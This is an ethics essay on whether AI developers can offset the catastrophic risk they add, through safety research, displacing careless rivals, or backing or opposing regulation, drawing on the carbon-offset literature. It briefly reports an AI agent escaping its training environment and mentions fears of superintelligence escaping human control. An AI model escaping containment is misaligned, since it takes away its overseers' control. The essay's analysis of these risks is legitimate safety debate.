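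Whether the developer has raised the risk or failed to lower it matters little to the people at risk, who had a right to be in less danger either way. A more promising reply is to drop the boater example but keep the baseline, so that only costly risk reduction can count as an offset. But the gunman case would still be a problem. Suppose that dissolving the bullets cost him his life savings, so that he had no duty to do it. Shooting beside the crowd would still be outrageous, and the Moralized Baseline could not explain why. Hill's other reasons could, since the gunman endangers people out of a curiosity that he could have satisfied in an empty field.

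Hill does not discuss AI, but his duty of easy rescue would cover a good deal of safety work. If a developer already knows how to detect a dangerous kind of deception in models, telling its rivals is a small sacrifice. Whether a sacrifice is small also depends on how much a company has. A research programme costing $100 million would use less than a thousandth of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand, which is like asking a person with $50,000 in savings for about $38. If the programme lowered the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would prevent 800,000 expected deaths. If people have a duty to flick the switch on the river, it is hard to see why a developer would not have a duty to pay for that programme.

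If so, the developer that promised nothing is not much better off than the one that promised research worth 4 units. If the research required little sacrifice, the developer owed it anyway, and it has also imposed 4 units of risk. Only safety work that requires a real sacrifice could then serve as an offset, such as giving away a method that makes models safer and more reliable when the company could have kept it secret and used it to win customers from rivals.

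## Preventing other developers' risks, by competition or by law

A developer that gives its rivals a valuable safety method may sacrifice a lot and go well beyond its duty. Barry and Cullity (2021) would still doubt that the gift offsets anything, because it lowers the risk by stopping other developers from adding to it. They distinguish *sequestering*, which removes risk-causing material that is already there, from *forestalling*, which stops other people from adding more. Berkey illustrates the distinction with two air travellers. Amy sequesters, by paying for trees that will absorb her share of the carbon from her flight. Craig pays for cleaner cooking stoves, which forestalls emissions because the households that receive them emit less than they otherwise would.

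If both travellers calculate correctly, the air ends up with the same amount of carbon either way. But Barry and Cullity think that Amy can offset her flight and Craig usually can't. Barry repeated the point in his abstract for Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2022), where he classed supplying stoves with paying people not to emit.

AI developers often defend themselves by saying they prevent risks that other developers would create. A company lowers the risk by changing what others do when it keeps a careless rival out of the lead, shares its alignment methods or wins a law that restrains the whole industry.

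### Paying Ned to stay ashore

The case behind this view is Boating and Buying Off. Ned plans to take his boat out, which would release 100 units of toxin into the river, and does not plan to extract any. His neighbour pays him to cancel the trip, then goes boating himself and releases 100 units. The river ends up as toxic as if the neighbour had done nothing and Ned had gone. The neighbour has imposed no risk by the Standard Baseline, and the Moralized Baseline gives the same result as long as he had no duty to buy Ned off.

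Barry and Cullity think the neighbour still acts wrongly, and they add an Attributional Baseline to explain why. As Berkey sets it out, this is the risk people would face if the agent did nothing and the other person did not endanger them either. Here, it is the risk if neither man went boating on the river. Compared with that baseline, the neighbour has added 100 units and one expected cancer death.

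For a developer, let *f* be the part of *s* that consists of stopping other people from imposing risks. The Attributional Baseline is then *p* − *f*, and the risk that the developer has imposed is

(*p* + *a* − *s*) − (*p* − *f*) = *a* − (*s* − *f*).

In the earlier hypothetical, a developer added two percentage points of risk and removed three. Suppose a careless rival would have added those three points if the developer had not taken its place. The total falls from 10 percent to 9, but it would be 7 with neither company, so the developer has still imposed two points of risk. It gets no credit for arguing that somebody worse would have built the model anyway.

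This agrees with Deigan's verdict on Zap Replacement, where A stops B from zapping C and then zaps C himself. It fits less well with Stefánsson's driver, who pays his neighbour not to make the same trip. Although this is forestalling, it was one of the few offsets that seemed to prevent the very harm the driver would have caused.

Chappell (2020), in *Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?*, defends the opposite view with a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Polluter has a barrel of toxic waste and sees her neighbour about to pour his into the river. She pays him to dispose of it safely, then dumps her own in the river, which ruins a farm downstream. Chappell blames the neighbour. He would have ruined the farm even without Polluter, whereas she would have found a harmless way to dispose of her barrel if not for him. Polluter also paid for the disposal of one of the two barrels, while the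 neighbour paid for neither.

One of Chappell's readers replied with a story about a shark. I pull you out of the sea just before a shark reaches you, and then I throw you back because somebody offers me $10 to do it. The shark eats you just as it would have if I had never been there, and I am clearly to blame. Chappell told another reader that he had been thinking of low stakes, such as damage to crops. He allowed that if the waste would kill people, Polluter might well have to pay off her neighbour and also keep her own barrel out of the river. With extinction at stake, even this sympathetic view of forestalling does little to excuse the risk a developer adds.

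Chappell's defence also works fully only if Polluter would have kept her waste out of the river if her neighbour had kept his out. If she would have dumped it anyway and paid him to ease her conscience, Chappell thinks both are responsible, though the neighbour more so. The defence would therefore fully cover a developer that says it builds only because others do only if that claim is true, and nobody can check it while the others are still building.

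### The option that leaves the least toxin

Berkey agrees that the man who buys Ned off acts wrongly, but doubts that the Attributional Baseline explains why. He points out that the man's trip has every feature that made Ned's trip wrong. The man also takes advantage of Ned's bad intentions by using them to justify a trip that benefits only him and that nobody could otherwise justify.

On this explanation, the man's other options matter. Suppose he could either pay $100 to run an extractor that removes 100 units or pay Ned $100 to stay ashore. He could have gone boating and used the extractor regardless of what Ned was planning, so he does not need Ned's plan to justify the trip. Berkey thinks that paying Ned would then be a much less serious wrong, if it is wrong at all. But if Ned will stay ashore for $50, the man can go boating at half the price because Ned was about to do something wrong.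 Berkey finds this more objectionable, even though the town is no worse off.

He then combines the options. The river already holds 1,000 units, the man's trip will add 100, and Ned's would add another 100.

| What the man does besides boating | Cost | Units left in the river | By the Attributional Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts 100 units while Ned goes boating | $100 | 1,100 | Permissible |
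| Pays Ned to stay ashore | $50 | 1,100 | Wrong |
| Pays Ned to stay ashore and extracts 50 units | $100 | 1,050 | Wrong |

The townspeople have strong reason to prefer the last option, which leaves the least toxin and costs the man no more than extracting alone. But once he has paid Ned, the baseline no longer includes Ned's trip and is 1,000 units, so the man has imposed 50 units, or half an expected death. If he only extracts, Ned's 100 units stay in the baseline and the man has imposed nothing. Berkey concludes that a theory that permits the first option and forbids the last must be false.

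Barry and Cullity suggest at one point that forestalling might be justified when it is needed to reduce the overall risk. Berkey replies that forestalling still earns no credit against their baseline, and that in a later example they deny that a lower overall risk is enough justification.

Under Berkey's own rule, anyone who imposes a risk must spend at least what it would cost to offset all of it by sequestering, and must spend the money on whatever mix of methods leaves people safest. The man must therefore spend at least $100, and he must use it to keep Ned ashore and extract 50 units, rather than only to extract.

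Berkey's rule becomes more demanding when many people ignore it. Carbon offsets are cheap partly because most people who should buy them don't, which leaves the easiest projects for those who do. Berkey infers that a conscientious traveller should pay what it would cost to sequester their emissions if everyone offset their luxury emissions, and that this is far more than offset sellers charge. Something similar may be true of safety work. If a company can reduce risk cheaply because its rivals have neglected obvious precautions, spending only that small amount would not fulfil its duty under Berkey's rule.

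### A river without extractors

Berkey also considers a river for which nobody has invented an extractor. No amount of fun can justify an expected death, so nobody may go boating there, and Ned's plan to go anyway does not change this. If the same reasoning applies to AI, whether developers may add risk depends largely on whether anything in AI safety works like an extractor.

Defending society against other developers' systems that are already in use comes closest to offsetting the risk a developer adds. Once a company has released an open-weight model, people keep copies all over the world and nobody can recall them. Programmers can still repair the software that such a model could attack, and governments can stockpile vaccines against diseases it might help somebody make. These measures protect people from an existing danger, though they don't remove it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles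 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Amodei's view that other AI may be the best protection against careless or malicious AI. If he is right, the best defense relies on the developer's own AI, and each improvement to that AI may also make it more dangerous.

Defences of this kind mostly address misuse. People who fear that superintelligence will escape human control are worried about systems that don't exist yet, so there is nothing to remove. A developer can reduce that danger by holding back its own work or by changing what other people do (forestalling). The closest equivalent to planting trees might be buying advanced computer chips and leaving them idle, since the chips already exist and somebody could use them to train a dangerous model, but buying them would encourage manufacturers to make more.

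Sharing alignment methods with rivals is like giving out stoves, whatever the research turns out to be worth. Families who cook on smoky stoves usually do nothing wrong, so Craig does not profit from anyone's wrongdoing. A developer can't easily make the same defense. If its rivals act wrongly by building models without its method, then it relies on their wrongdoing, as the boater relies on Ned's. If they do nothing wrong, the developer presumably does nothing wrong by building a similar model and needs no offset. A method that rivals can apply to models already in service more plausibly counts as extraction.

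If there is no extractor for extinction risk, then by Berkey's rule no amount of forestalling can justify imposing it. Berkey does not discuss AI, and the boater in his example is out for pleasure. In a footnote, he accepts that one person's bad intentions can sometimes make another person's act permissible. For example, if I am about to murder someone, a bystander may injure me to stop me. The victim's interest in staying alive justifies the bystander's act, and a developer might likewise say that it builds AI to protect the public from a careless company.

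This is the lesser-evil defence again, and it works only if building the AI is itself what protects people. In Boating and Buying Off, the payment keeps Ned ashore, and the boat trip does nothing to stop him. A better model for the developer would be a river with a single boat for hire. If the man hires it and releases 60 units, Ned cannot hire it and release 100, so the town is spared 40 units. This holds only if there is no other boat for Ned to hire. Even then, the town would be better off if the man hired the boat and left it tied to the dock.

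### Whether careful companies displaced anyone

Suppose for every model a careful company builds, its rivals build *d* fewer, each of which would have been *k* times as dangerous. Each careful model adds one unit of risk and removes *dk* units, so total risk falls only if *dk* is greater than one. If it takes two careful models to keep one careless model off the market, *d* is one half, and the careless model has to be more than twice as dangerous as a careful one. If the careful company makes its rivals hurry and build more, *d* is negative and total risk rises whatever the value of *k*.

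OpenAI was an early test of preventing another developer's risks by competing with it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped to found OpenAI later that year. Google stayed in the field, and in 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off an "overnight race" according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, a group that opposes the influence of money in politics. Several of OpenAI's senior staff had already left to start Anthropic, which they meant to be more careful. Campaign Legal Center now describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the chief competitors in releasing ever more advanced models, with Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceX also at work. The two companies are still competing, though OpenAI's charter promises that it will stop competing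 with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building highly advanced AI first, and help it instead.

Each of these founders wanted to keep less careful people from leading, and each time the number of serious competitors went up. This does not prove that *d* is negative, since a rival can stay in business and still build less than it otherwise would have. Displacement is most plausible over a year or two, because factories can make only so many advanced chips and a chip that Anthropic uses is one that OpenAI can't. Over a longer period, the extra demand pays for new factories. Likewise, some of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October might otherwise have gone to its rivals, but a well-regarded new company may also have attracted investors who would have stayed out of AI.

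People at the AI companies mostly describe competition as speeding up development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei had already conceded that a company in the lead speeds up the field.

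Amodei has a better argument about *k*. In his November essay, he argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on the developer and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Whether people can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it and how well anyone can see what it is doing. If so, a careless company's model could be many times as dangerous as a careful one's. But a large *k* helps only if *d* is above zero, and the history gives little reason to think *d* is far above zero. Careful companies can more easily show that rivals have copied some of their practices, which counts as a gift of stoves rather than displacement.

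### Asking for rules that bind everyone

Political advocacy is also forestalling, but a successful advocate has to obey the new rule too. Suppose the man on the river campaigns for a limit of 50 units per boat and the town adopts it. He and Ned now release 50 units each. Half of the improvement comes from his own restraint, which lowers *a*, and half from limiting Ned's release.

He gives up as much as Ned does, so he no longer exploits Ned's bad intentions in the way that troubled Berkey. But under the Attributional Baseline, he still imposes the 50 units he puts in the river. Until the limit passes, a man who campaigns for it and goes boating every weekend still releases the full 100 units each time.

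Chappell's main complaint about the neighbour with the barrel was that he would do his share only if somebody paid him. A milder version applies to a company that will slow down only if its rivals do, because it also makes doing its share depend on what it gets from others. The company has a better excuse than the neighbour if stopping alone would hand the lead to a careless rival, and that excuse again depends on *d* and *k*.

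In September 2026, without an agreement among developers to do so, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They concluded that AI companies need shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

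OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, gives keeping people in control as the reason both for continuing to build AI and for limiting it. As Constantin describes the proposal, companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure of capability. It wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

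They do not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to promise the same. A company could make that promise today without waiting for others. The agreed limits could remove much more risk, but they have not removed any so far.

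### What the developers supported and paid for

In 2024, Anthropic asked for changes to a Californian AI bill, SB 1047, and then judged that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed a less strict Californian bill, SB 53, shortly before it became law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI that same year. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

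Amodei went over some of this history on December 7, 2026, in a long post answering a critic of Anthropic's record. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), published a translation. He promised that Anthropic would support five measures:

- internal risk assessments
- mandatory tests and audits
- evaluators inside the companies with the access that employees have
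- waiting periods to slow the process by which AI builds better AI
- rules under which serious safety problems delay or stop a model's release.

He added that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed. He described Anthropic's past approach as pragmatic, aiming for the strictest rules that could pass, and said that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had criticised it.

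He also admitted that Anthropic should not have presented its leaked draft of federal legislation in a form that looked like a finished bill, and that the draft's clause on overriding state laws was too broad. He denied that Anthropic had given up on stricter rules.

Altman and Musk welcomed Amodei's proposals in September, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Stanton notes that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that federal legislation has largely stalled, though this may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

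The companies and their leaders have also funded election campaigns, on opposite sides. Stan (2026) describes two networks in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on US elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its large donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Amodei gave it $1 million himself, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

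AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in 2026. The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and was seeking a Democratic nomination for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Most Republicans whom either side had backed lost in the general election. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

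The Bores race shows why advocacy shouldn't be measured by its cost. Part of Public First's spending only cancelled out the other network's, and voters then chose someone with similar views on safety. Campaign Legal Center objects to both sides' spending. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to such groups, and argues that money on this scale drowns out everyone else with a stake in the rules. On that view, a company that wins a good law this way may lower people's risk while reducing their say in how it is regulated.

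### One law, many supporters

Suppose three AI companies all support a law that lowers catastrophic risk by three percentage points, and the law passes only if all three support it. Each can truthfully say that without its support the risk would be three points higher. If each claims credit for all three points to justify capability work that adds two, the companies together add six points while the law removes only three. A starting risk of 10 percent then rises to 13 percent, even though each company correctly calculated the effect of its own support.

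The opposite problem arises if the support of any two companies is enough and more than two support the law. The law would then have passed even if one of them had not supported it, so no single company made the difference, and none can claim credit for a law they won together. Offsetting schemes usually require *additionality*, meaning that the reduction would not have happened without the offset. A company that joins a campaign already certain to succeed fails this test. Chappell meets the same difficulty when he adds a philanthropist who would have paid the neighbour not to pollute if Polluter had not. Without Polluter, there would then have been no pollution at all, though she did pay to prevent one barrel. He says he does not know what to think about this case.

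The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide such credit. For each order in which the three companies could join the campaign, the credit goes to the company whose arrival is enough to pass the law. That is the last company to join if all three are needed, and the second if two are enough. In both cases, each company is decisive in a third of the orders, so it gets a third of the credit, or one point. The shares add up to three points, so no reduction is counted twice. In reality, the legislators, campaigners and voters who helped would need shares too, which would leave each company with less than one point.

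A company deciding what to do now does not yet know whether the law will pass, so it can calculate the credit for its advocacy by multiplying the increase in the law's chance of passing by the law's effect. If its support raises the chance from 50 to 55 percent and the law would reduce risk by three points, the credit is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points. To offset two added points of risk this way, the company would have to raise the chance by about 67 percentage points, and few companies could honestly claim so much influence over a legislature. But when each of three companies expects the other two to support the law and knows that all three are needed, this method also leads each to claim nearly all three points. A careful company would therefore calculate both this figure and its fair share of the law's effect, and claim the smaller.

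### Lobbying against rules

Opposing a protective law can add risk if supporting it can reduce risk. A campaign that cuts the chance of the same law passing from 50 percent to 40 percent adds 0.3 points of risk, which should be counted in *a* just as the danger from the company's own models is.

Under the Attributional Baseline, a company can't make up for helping to defeat one law by supporting another. Suppose a company helps to pass one law that restrains its rivals and helps to defeat a second that would have restrained them equally. The total risk is unchanged, so the company has imposed no risk under the Standard Baseline. Under the Attributional Baseline, it gets no credit for the risk it stopped its rivals from imposing, but the risk it left them free to impose still counts against it. This result is harsh, but it has some appeal, because the people the second law would have protected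 have a complaint against the company, which it can't answer by pointing to its support for the first.

A developer can object to a safety bill without adding risk. Amodei's pragmatic strategy is sound if the strict version of a bill would have failed and the weaker version passed because of his company's changes, but if the strict version would have passed, those changes made people less safe. It is hard to tell whether the changes to SB 1047 helped, because the governor vetoed even the amended bill, and nobody knows whether a simpler or stricter one would have fared better.

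It is also not always clear whose lobbying it was. Brockman and his wife gave to Leading the Future, but their donations are not OpenAI's. His support for a single national set of rules is consistent with his proposal for agreed limits, since national rules could include them. But a network that helps remove state laws before Congress has replaced them adds risk in the meantime, and its funders share the responsibility.

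A federal law can also lose much of its benefit by overriding state laws. Suppose state laws lower the risk by one point and a new federal law would lower it by two, in ways that do not overlap. If the federal law sets a minimum and leaves the state laws in place, the risk falls by three points in total. If it replaces them, the total is two, and the company that wrote the federal law can claim a share of only one point, because the state laws had already provided the other.

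## Whether a risk of extinction can be offset at any price

A company that claims a share of the credit for a protective law assumes that enough credit would make up for the risk it adds. John and colleagues think that for most kinds of offset, no amount is enough. They prove that five plausible principles, one of which allows offsetting, cannot all be true, so anyone who believes in offsetting has to give up one of the other four.

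### Five principles that conflict

The principles concern offsets that protect other people from the kind of harm the victims suffer, as when Marvin burns down a house and then pays for fire safety elsewhere.

- *Minimal Offsetting*: at least one act that would otherwise be wrong becomes permissible if the agent also does a good act of this kind.
- *No Extreme Offsets*: at least one wrong is so serious that no possible good act could make it permissible.
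- *Non-Arbitrariness*: if a good act can make one wrong permissible, then some good act, perhaps a bigger one, can do the same for any wrong that is only negligibly more serious.
- *Transitivity*: if one wrong is no less serious than a second, and the second is no less serious than a third, then the first is no less serious than the third.
- *Deontic Density*: if one act is noticeably more seriously wrong than another, some possible act falls between them.

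The proof has four steps:

1. By Minimal Offsetting, there is a wrong that someone can offset. Call it *b*₁.
2. By Deontic Density and Transitivity, there is a series of possible wrongs from *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, each negligibly worse than the one before. *b*ₙ can be any atrocity you like.
3. By Non-Arbitrariness, since someone can offset *b*₁, someone can offset *b*₂, and therefore *b*₃, and so on to the end.
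4. So someone can offset *b*ₙ. Since *b*ₙ could be any wrong at all, no wrong is too serious to offset, which contradicts No Extreme Offsets.

The price may rise at every step, and the argument doesn't require that anyone be able to afford it. Step 2 needs slightly more than the literal wording of Deontic Density, which allows a gap with acts packed close to both edges and no series of small steps across it. According to a footnote, the principle is meant to rule out large gaps altogether.

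The proof doesn't affect offsets that work by preventing harm. If Hiroki is certain to catch whatever he drops, he can drop a bomb as safely as a brick, so people can reject No Extreme Offsets for this kind of offset without giving up much. The same goes for a safeguard that reliably stops a developer's own model from hurting anyone, however dangerous the model would be without it.

Research that makes a rival's model safer is different, because it leaves the developer's own model just as dangerous. Both models may threaten the same eight billion people, so the research helps the potential victims. But a similar proof applies to offsets that help victims, since no payment to the family in the house would make it permissible to burn them.

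### What it costs to give up each principle

Someone who gives up No Extreme Offsets has to accept that a large enough good deed could make murder or genocide permissible. Scott Alexander's blog post *Ethics Offsets*, on Slate Star Codex, shows how hard it can be to explain why such offsets would be wrong. Alexander imagines a murderer with unlimited money who saves ten local people just like his victim. The best objection Alexander can find is that the murderer breaks a rule that less scrupulous people may then break too, but he wonders whether the murderer could offset that as well.

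In *Can we offset immorality?*, Askell gave three reasons against offsetting grave wrongs that people who judge acts by the harm they do could accept. The worse an act is, the less likely it is that doing it and offsetting it is the best option available. A society that tolerated such offsetting would also lose valuable norms, and people who got used to it would probably do more harm over their lives. She concluded that people may offset trivial wrongs at most. But it troubled her that all three reasons depend on how the world happens to be, so committing a grave wrong and offsetting it might sometimes be the better choice.

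Giving up Transitivity looks no easier. Some philosophers doubt that "better than" is transitive for outcomes, but John and colleagues see no similar reason to doubt that "more seriously wrong than" is transitive for acts.

If Non-Arbitrariness is false, a tiny difference can decide whether an offset is possible. In one example, a $10,000 donation to a workplace safety group makes up for breaking a colleague's arm, but even millions of dollars would not make up for a very slightly worse break.

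Partial offsetting, which Foerster allows, makes this sound less absurd. Suppose the donation removes all the wrongness of the first break, and the best possible donation removes almost all the wrongness of the second. Then the first is permissible and the second is very slightly wrong. Full offsetting still has a limit, but wrongness rises gradually beyond it. Someone who takes this view must still explain why the limit is where it is.

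That leaves Deontic Density, which is rejected by what John and colleagues call "Clump Theories", views that put a wide gap between some wrongs and everything less serious. Such a theory might put the gap between killings in which the attacker meant to cause severe injury and reckless killings. John and colleagues reply that a person who barely intended the injury, under great pressure, may have acted no worse than someone who was extraordinarily reckless and cruel.

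Kantian ethics suggests another gap. Foerster explains that it distinguishes perfect duties, which people must always fulfil, from imperfect duties, which they have some choice about when to fulfil. Someone with an imperfect duty to help others may be free to refuse Ben because she has already helped Gail. But nothing she does for Gail could make it permissible to harm Ben intentionally, because she has a perfect duty not to. This would rule out offsets for intentional harm, but AI developers do not intend extinction, so a Kantian would need to explain how the theory treats a mere chance of unintended harm.

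John and colleagues choose to give up Minimal Offsetting. They point out that people reject offsets for many small wrongs, since hardly anyone thinks you may punch a colleague if you then give a lot of money to an anti-bullying charity. They suspect that people make an exception for carbon partly because the victims of emissions are anonymous, and poor or not yet born. People may also confuse thinking that a traveller ought to buy an offset with thinking that a traveller who has bought one did nothing wrong. On this view, a developer that adds risk should do safety research, but the research does not make adding the risk permissible.

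### From a paper cut to a murder

John and colleagues have a more general argument against putting some wrongs in a separate, more serious class. Suppose giving someone a paper cut is in the lower class and murder is in the upper one. Some acts, such as firing a gun into a crowd, may turn out to be harmless but have some probability of being murder. That probability can rise from nearly zero to nearly one in steps as small as you like. If the seriousness of the wrong rises smoothly with the probability, these acts leave no gap in seriousness between the two classes.

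Someone could keep the gap by claiming that an act's seriousness jumps at a particular probability of killing somebody. But then a tiny increase in that probability would make the act far worse, which is hard to believe. Or they could claim that any chance of murder is as bad as murder, but that would forbid almost everything people do.

The same kind of series can be built for extinction risks. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction means eight expected deaths, and a one-in-ten risk means 800 million. If each act in the series is 1 percent riskier than the one before, it takes about 1,850 steps to get from the first risk to the second. If a developer can offset the first risk with enough safety work, it is hard to see where in the series offsetting stops being possible.

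Many experts take the upper end of this series seriously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent. It also cites a survey from that year of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates cover AI as a whole, so a single developer's contribution may be much smaller.

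The amount of risk from other sources can also limit how much a developer offsets. Suppose a rule requires a developer to remove three percentage points of other people's risk for every point it adds. If the risk from other sources is 10 percent, the developer can remove at most 10 points and so add at most about 3.3. This ceiling rises with the risk from other sources, regardless of how wrong it is to add risk, so a developer whose rivals are more reckless could add more.

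### Where to put a limit

The simplest proposal is to set a maximum acceptable probability of extinction. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing you and two members of your family. You would refuse. But you would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. Häggström thinks the chance that crossing a street sets off a global catastrophe is also greater than 10⁻³⁰, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

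So the highest acceptable probability of extinction is presumably above 10⁻³⁰. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this threshold a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 percent. He would not halt AI development over a smaller risk, partly because AI might protect people from other dangers. Häggström does not give a number, but his threshold is far below the present risk, which he estimates to be well into double-digit percentages.

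A limit of this kind has to cover the total risk from all models. If each new model brought a 2 percent chance of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 models. Häggström gives a rougher version of this warning. A company could also get around a limit on each model by splitting one dangerous project into several smaller ones.

No official figure is available either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing thresholds are mostly qualitative or concern what a model can do, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon.

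There is also no obvious reason to choose 2 percent instead of 2.1. Laws often set such arbitrary limits anyway. In Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), Alexander observes that everyone knows people don't suddenly mature when they turn 18, but a fixed age of consent is safer than leaving police officers to judge each case. A probability limit could be useful in the same way, though it would be a convention.

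Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, but this doesn't tell a developer where to stop adding risk, because it is equally true of a one-in-a-billion risk. An absolute bar on risking harm that can't be compensated would rule out crossing the street. If the bar isn't absolute, the impossibility of compensation gives no reason to stop at one point in the series rather than another.

Irreversibility has the same problem, even when people count the loss of all future generations. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. On that figure, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, compared with 8,000 if only people alive today count. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates include settlements across space, and on these even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives.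 Häggström distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and thinks taking these literally would make it impractical to cross a street.

Irreversibility is a good reason to require a lot of safety work in return for the risk, and to require it in advance. *The Morality of Carbon Offsets for Luxury Emissions* (Broadhead and Placani, 2021) defends offsets only when they counter an expected harm before it happens. To meet this condition, a developer would have to remove the risk before building.

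Nobody has asked the world's population whether it accepts any of these risks, large or small. If everyone had to agree, one refusal could block any project that affects many people, and Häggström thinks technological progress would stop. But people's willingness to accept a risk depends on its size, as with the passengers in the taxi, so consent can help set a limit, which irreversibility cannot.

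Häggström wants AI companies to get the public's collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. If voters or their representatives set a maximum acceptable risk, a slightly different number would have been just as reasonable, but theirs would have the authority of the people at risk. This seems the best answer to the objection that any limit is arbitrary.

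### Wrongs that extra good does not excuse

A limit might instead depend on the kind of wrong. Scott Alexander proposes on Slate Star Codex that people can offset axiology but not morality. He uses "axiology" for what makes the world better or worse, and "morality" for the rules that let people live together and trust each other. He sees no problem with a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year if its owner prevents 1.1 million tons elsewhere. But he would be uncomfortable with someone who spat in a stranger's face and paid to prevent another spitting, although spitting does far less damage than the emissions.

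Alexander makes an exception for enormous benefits. In a talk, Askell imagined giving her sister a paper cut and making up for it with a lifetime of work that saves thousands of people. He agrees that this is fine, but would be less happy if she prevented only one other paper cut. He calls his proposal "hand-wavy".

The proposal implies, oddly, that a developer might be able to offset a risk of extinction but not an insult, because social rules forbid insults and no settled rule forbids training a powerful model. Campaigners are trying to establish such a rule, for example through the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and if they succeeded, developers could no longer offset the same risk. But societies already have rules against endangering strangers, which the drunk driver breaks. If training a dangerous model breaks them too, an ordinary offset cannot excuse it even now.

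Broadhead and Placani make a similar distinction. Following the philosopher Julia Driver, they argue that emissions are wrong only because of the harm they do, so removing the expected harm removes the wrong. Other acts, such as disrespecting a person, are wrong in themselves, and an offset cannot undo that wrong. This suggests that a developer's safety research might cancel the added danger but would not answer the complaint that a few people risked everyone's lives without asking them.

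*Moral Indulgences* (Chan and Crummett 2019) considers morally indulgent people, who do something that would normally be wrong and then make up for it with an act that goes beyond duty and does more good than the first act did harm. The title refers to the indulgences that Catholics could once obtain by donating to the Church, which were meant to spare them divine punishment for their sins. Moral indulgence seems permissible when someone pollutes more than her fair share and buys a large carbon offset, but wrong when someone murders one person and saves two others in an unrelated way.

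Both people do more good than harm, so the surplus of good cannot explain the difference. Chan and Crummett explain it by asking whether everyone could act the same way, an idea found in Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism. If everyone who wanted to kill someone could do so and then save two others, fewer people might die, but anyone could be picked as a victim.

A developer that adds two percentage points of catastrophic risk and removes three also does more good than harm. If ten companies did this, starting from a risk of 10 percent, they would bring it down to zero. They wouldn't pick anyone out as a victim either, so their policy seems closer to the polluter's than to the murderer's. But 20 of the 30 points they removed would be risk they had added themselves, so two-thirds of their safety work would go into undoing one another's capability work, which they could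 have avoided by building nothing. The polluter also has a fair share of emissions to exceed, because everyone has to emit some carbon to live, whereas nobody needs to add extinction risk to live.

### The case for allowing offsets

Defenders of AI development can object that people endanger one another all the time. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker points out that a driver may run somebody over, and that someone who plays outside could catch a disease that wipes out humanity. He concludes that risking other people's deaths cannot be enough to make an act wrong.

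John and colleagues can accept this, since they reject offsets only for acts that would be wrong without them, and crossing a street is not wrong. But they too need a point at which a risk becomes wrong, and a series of small increases in risk will eventually cross it. On their view, a risk just below that point needs no offset, but a slightly larger one cannot be offset at all. Someone who believes in offsets can say that the offset required starts near zero and grows with the risk.

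John and colleagues could answer that an act just above the line is only very slightly wrong. But someone who allows offsets up to a limit can say the same about a risk just beyond the limit. The proof therefore shows that anyone who allows offsets for some risks and not others must accept a somewhat arbitrary boundary, but not that this boundary is worse than the one everyone already needs between acceptable and unacceptable risks.

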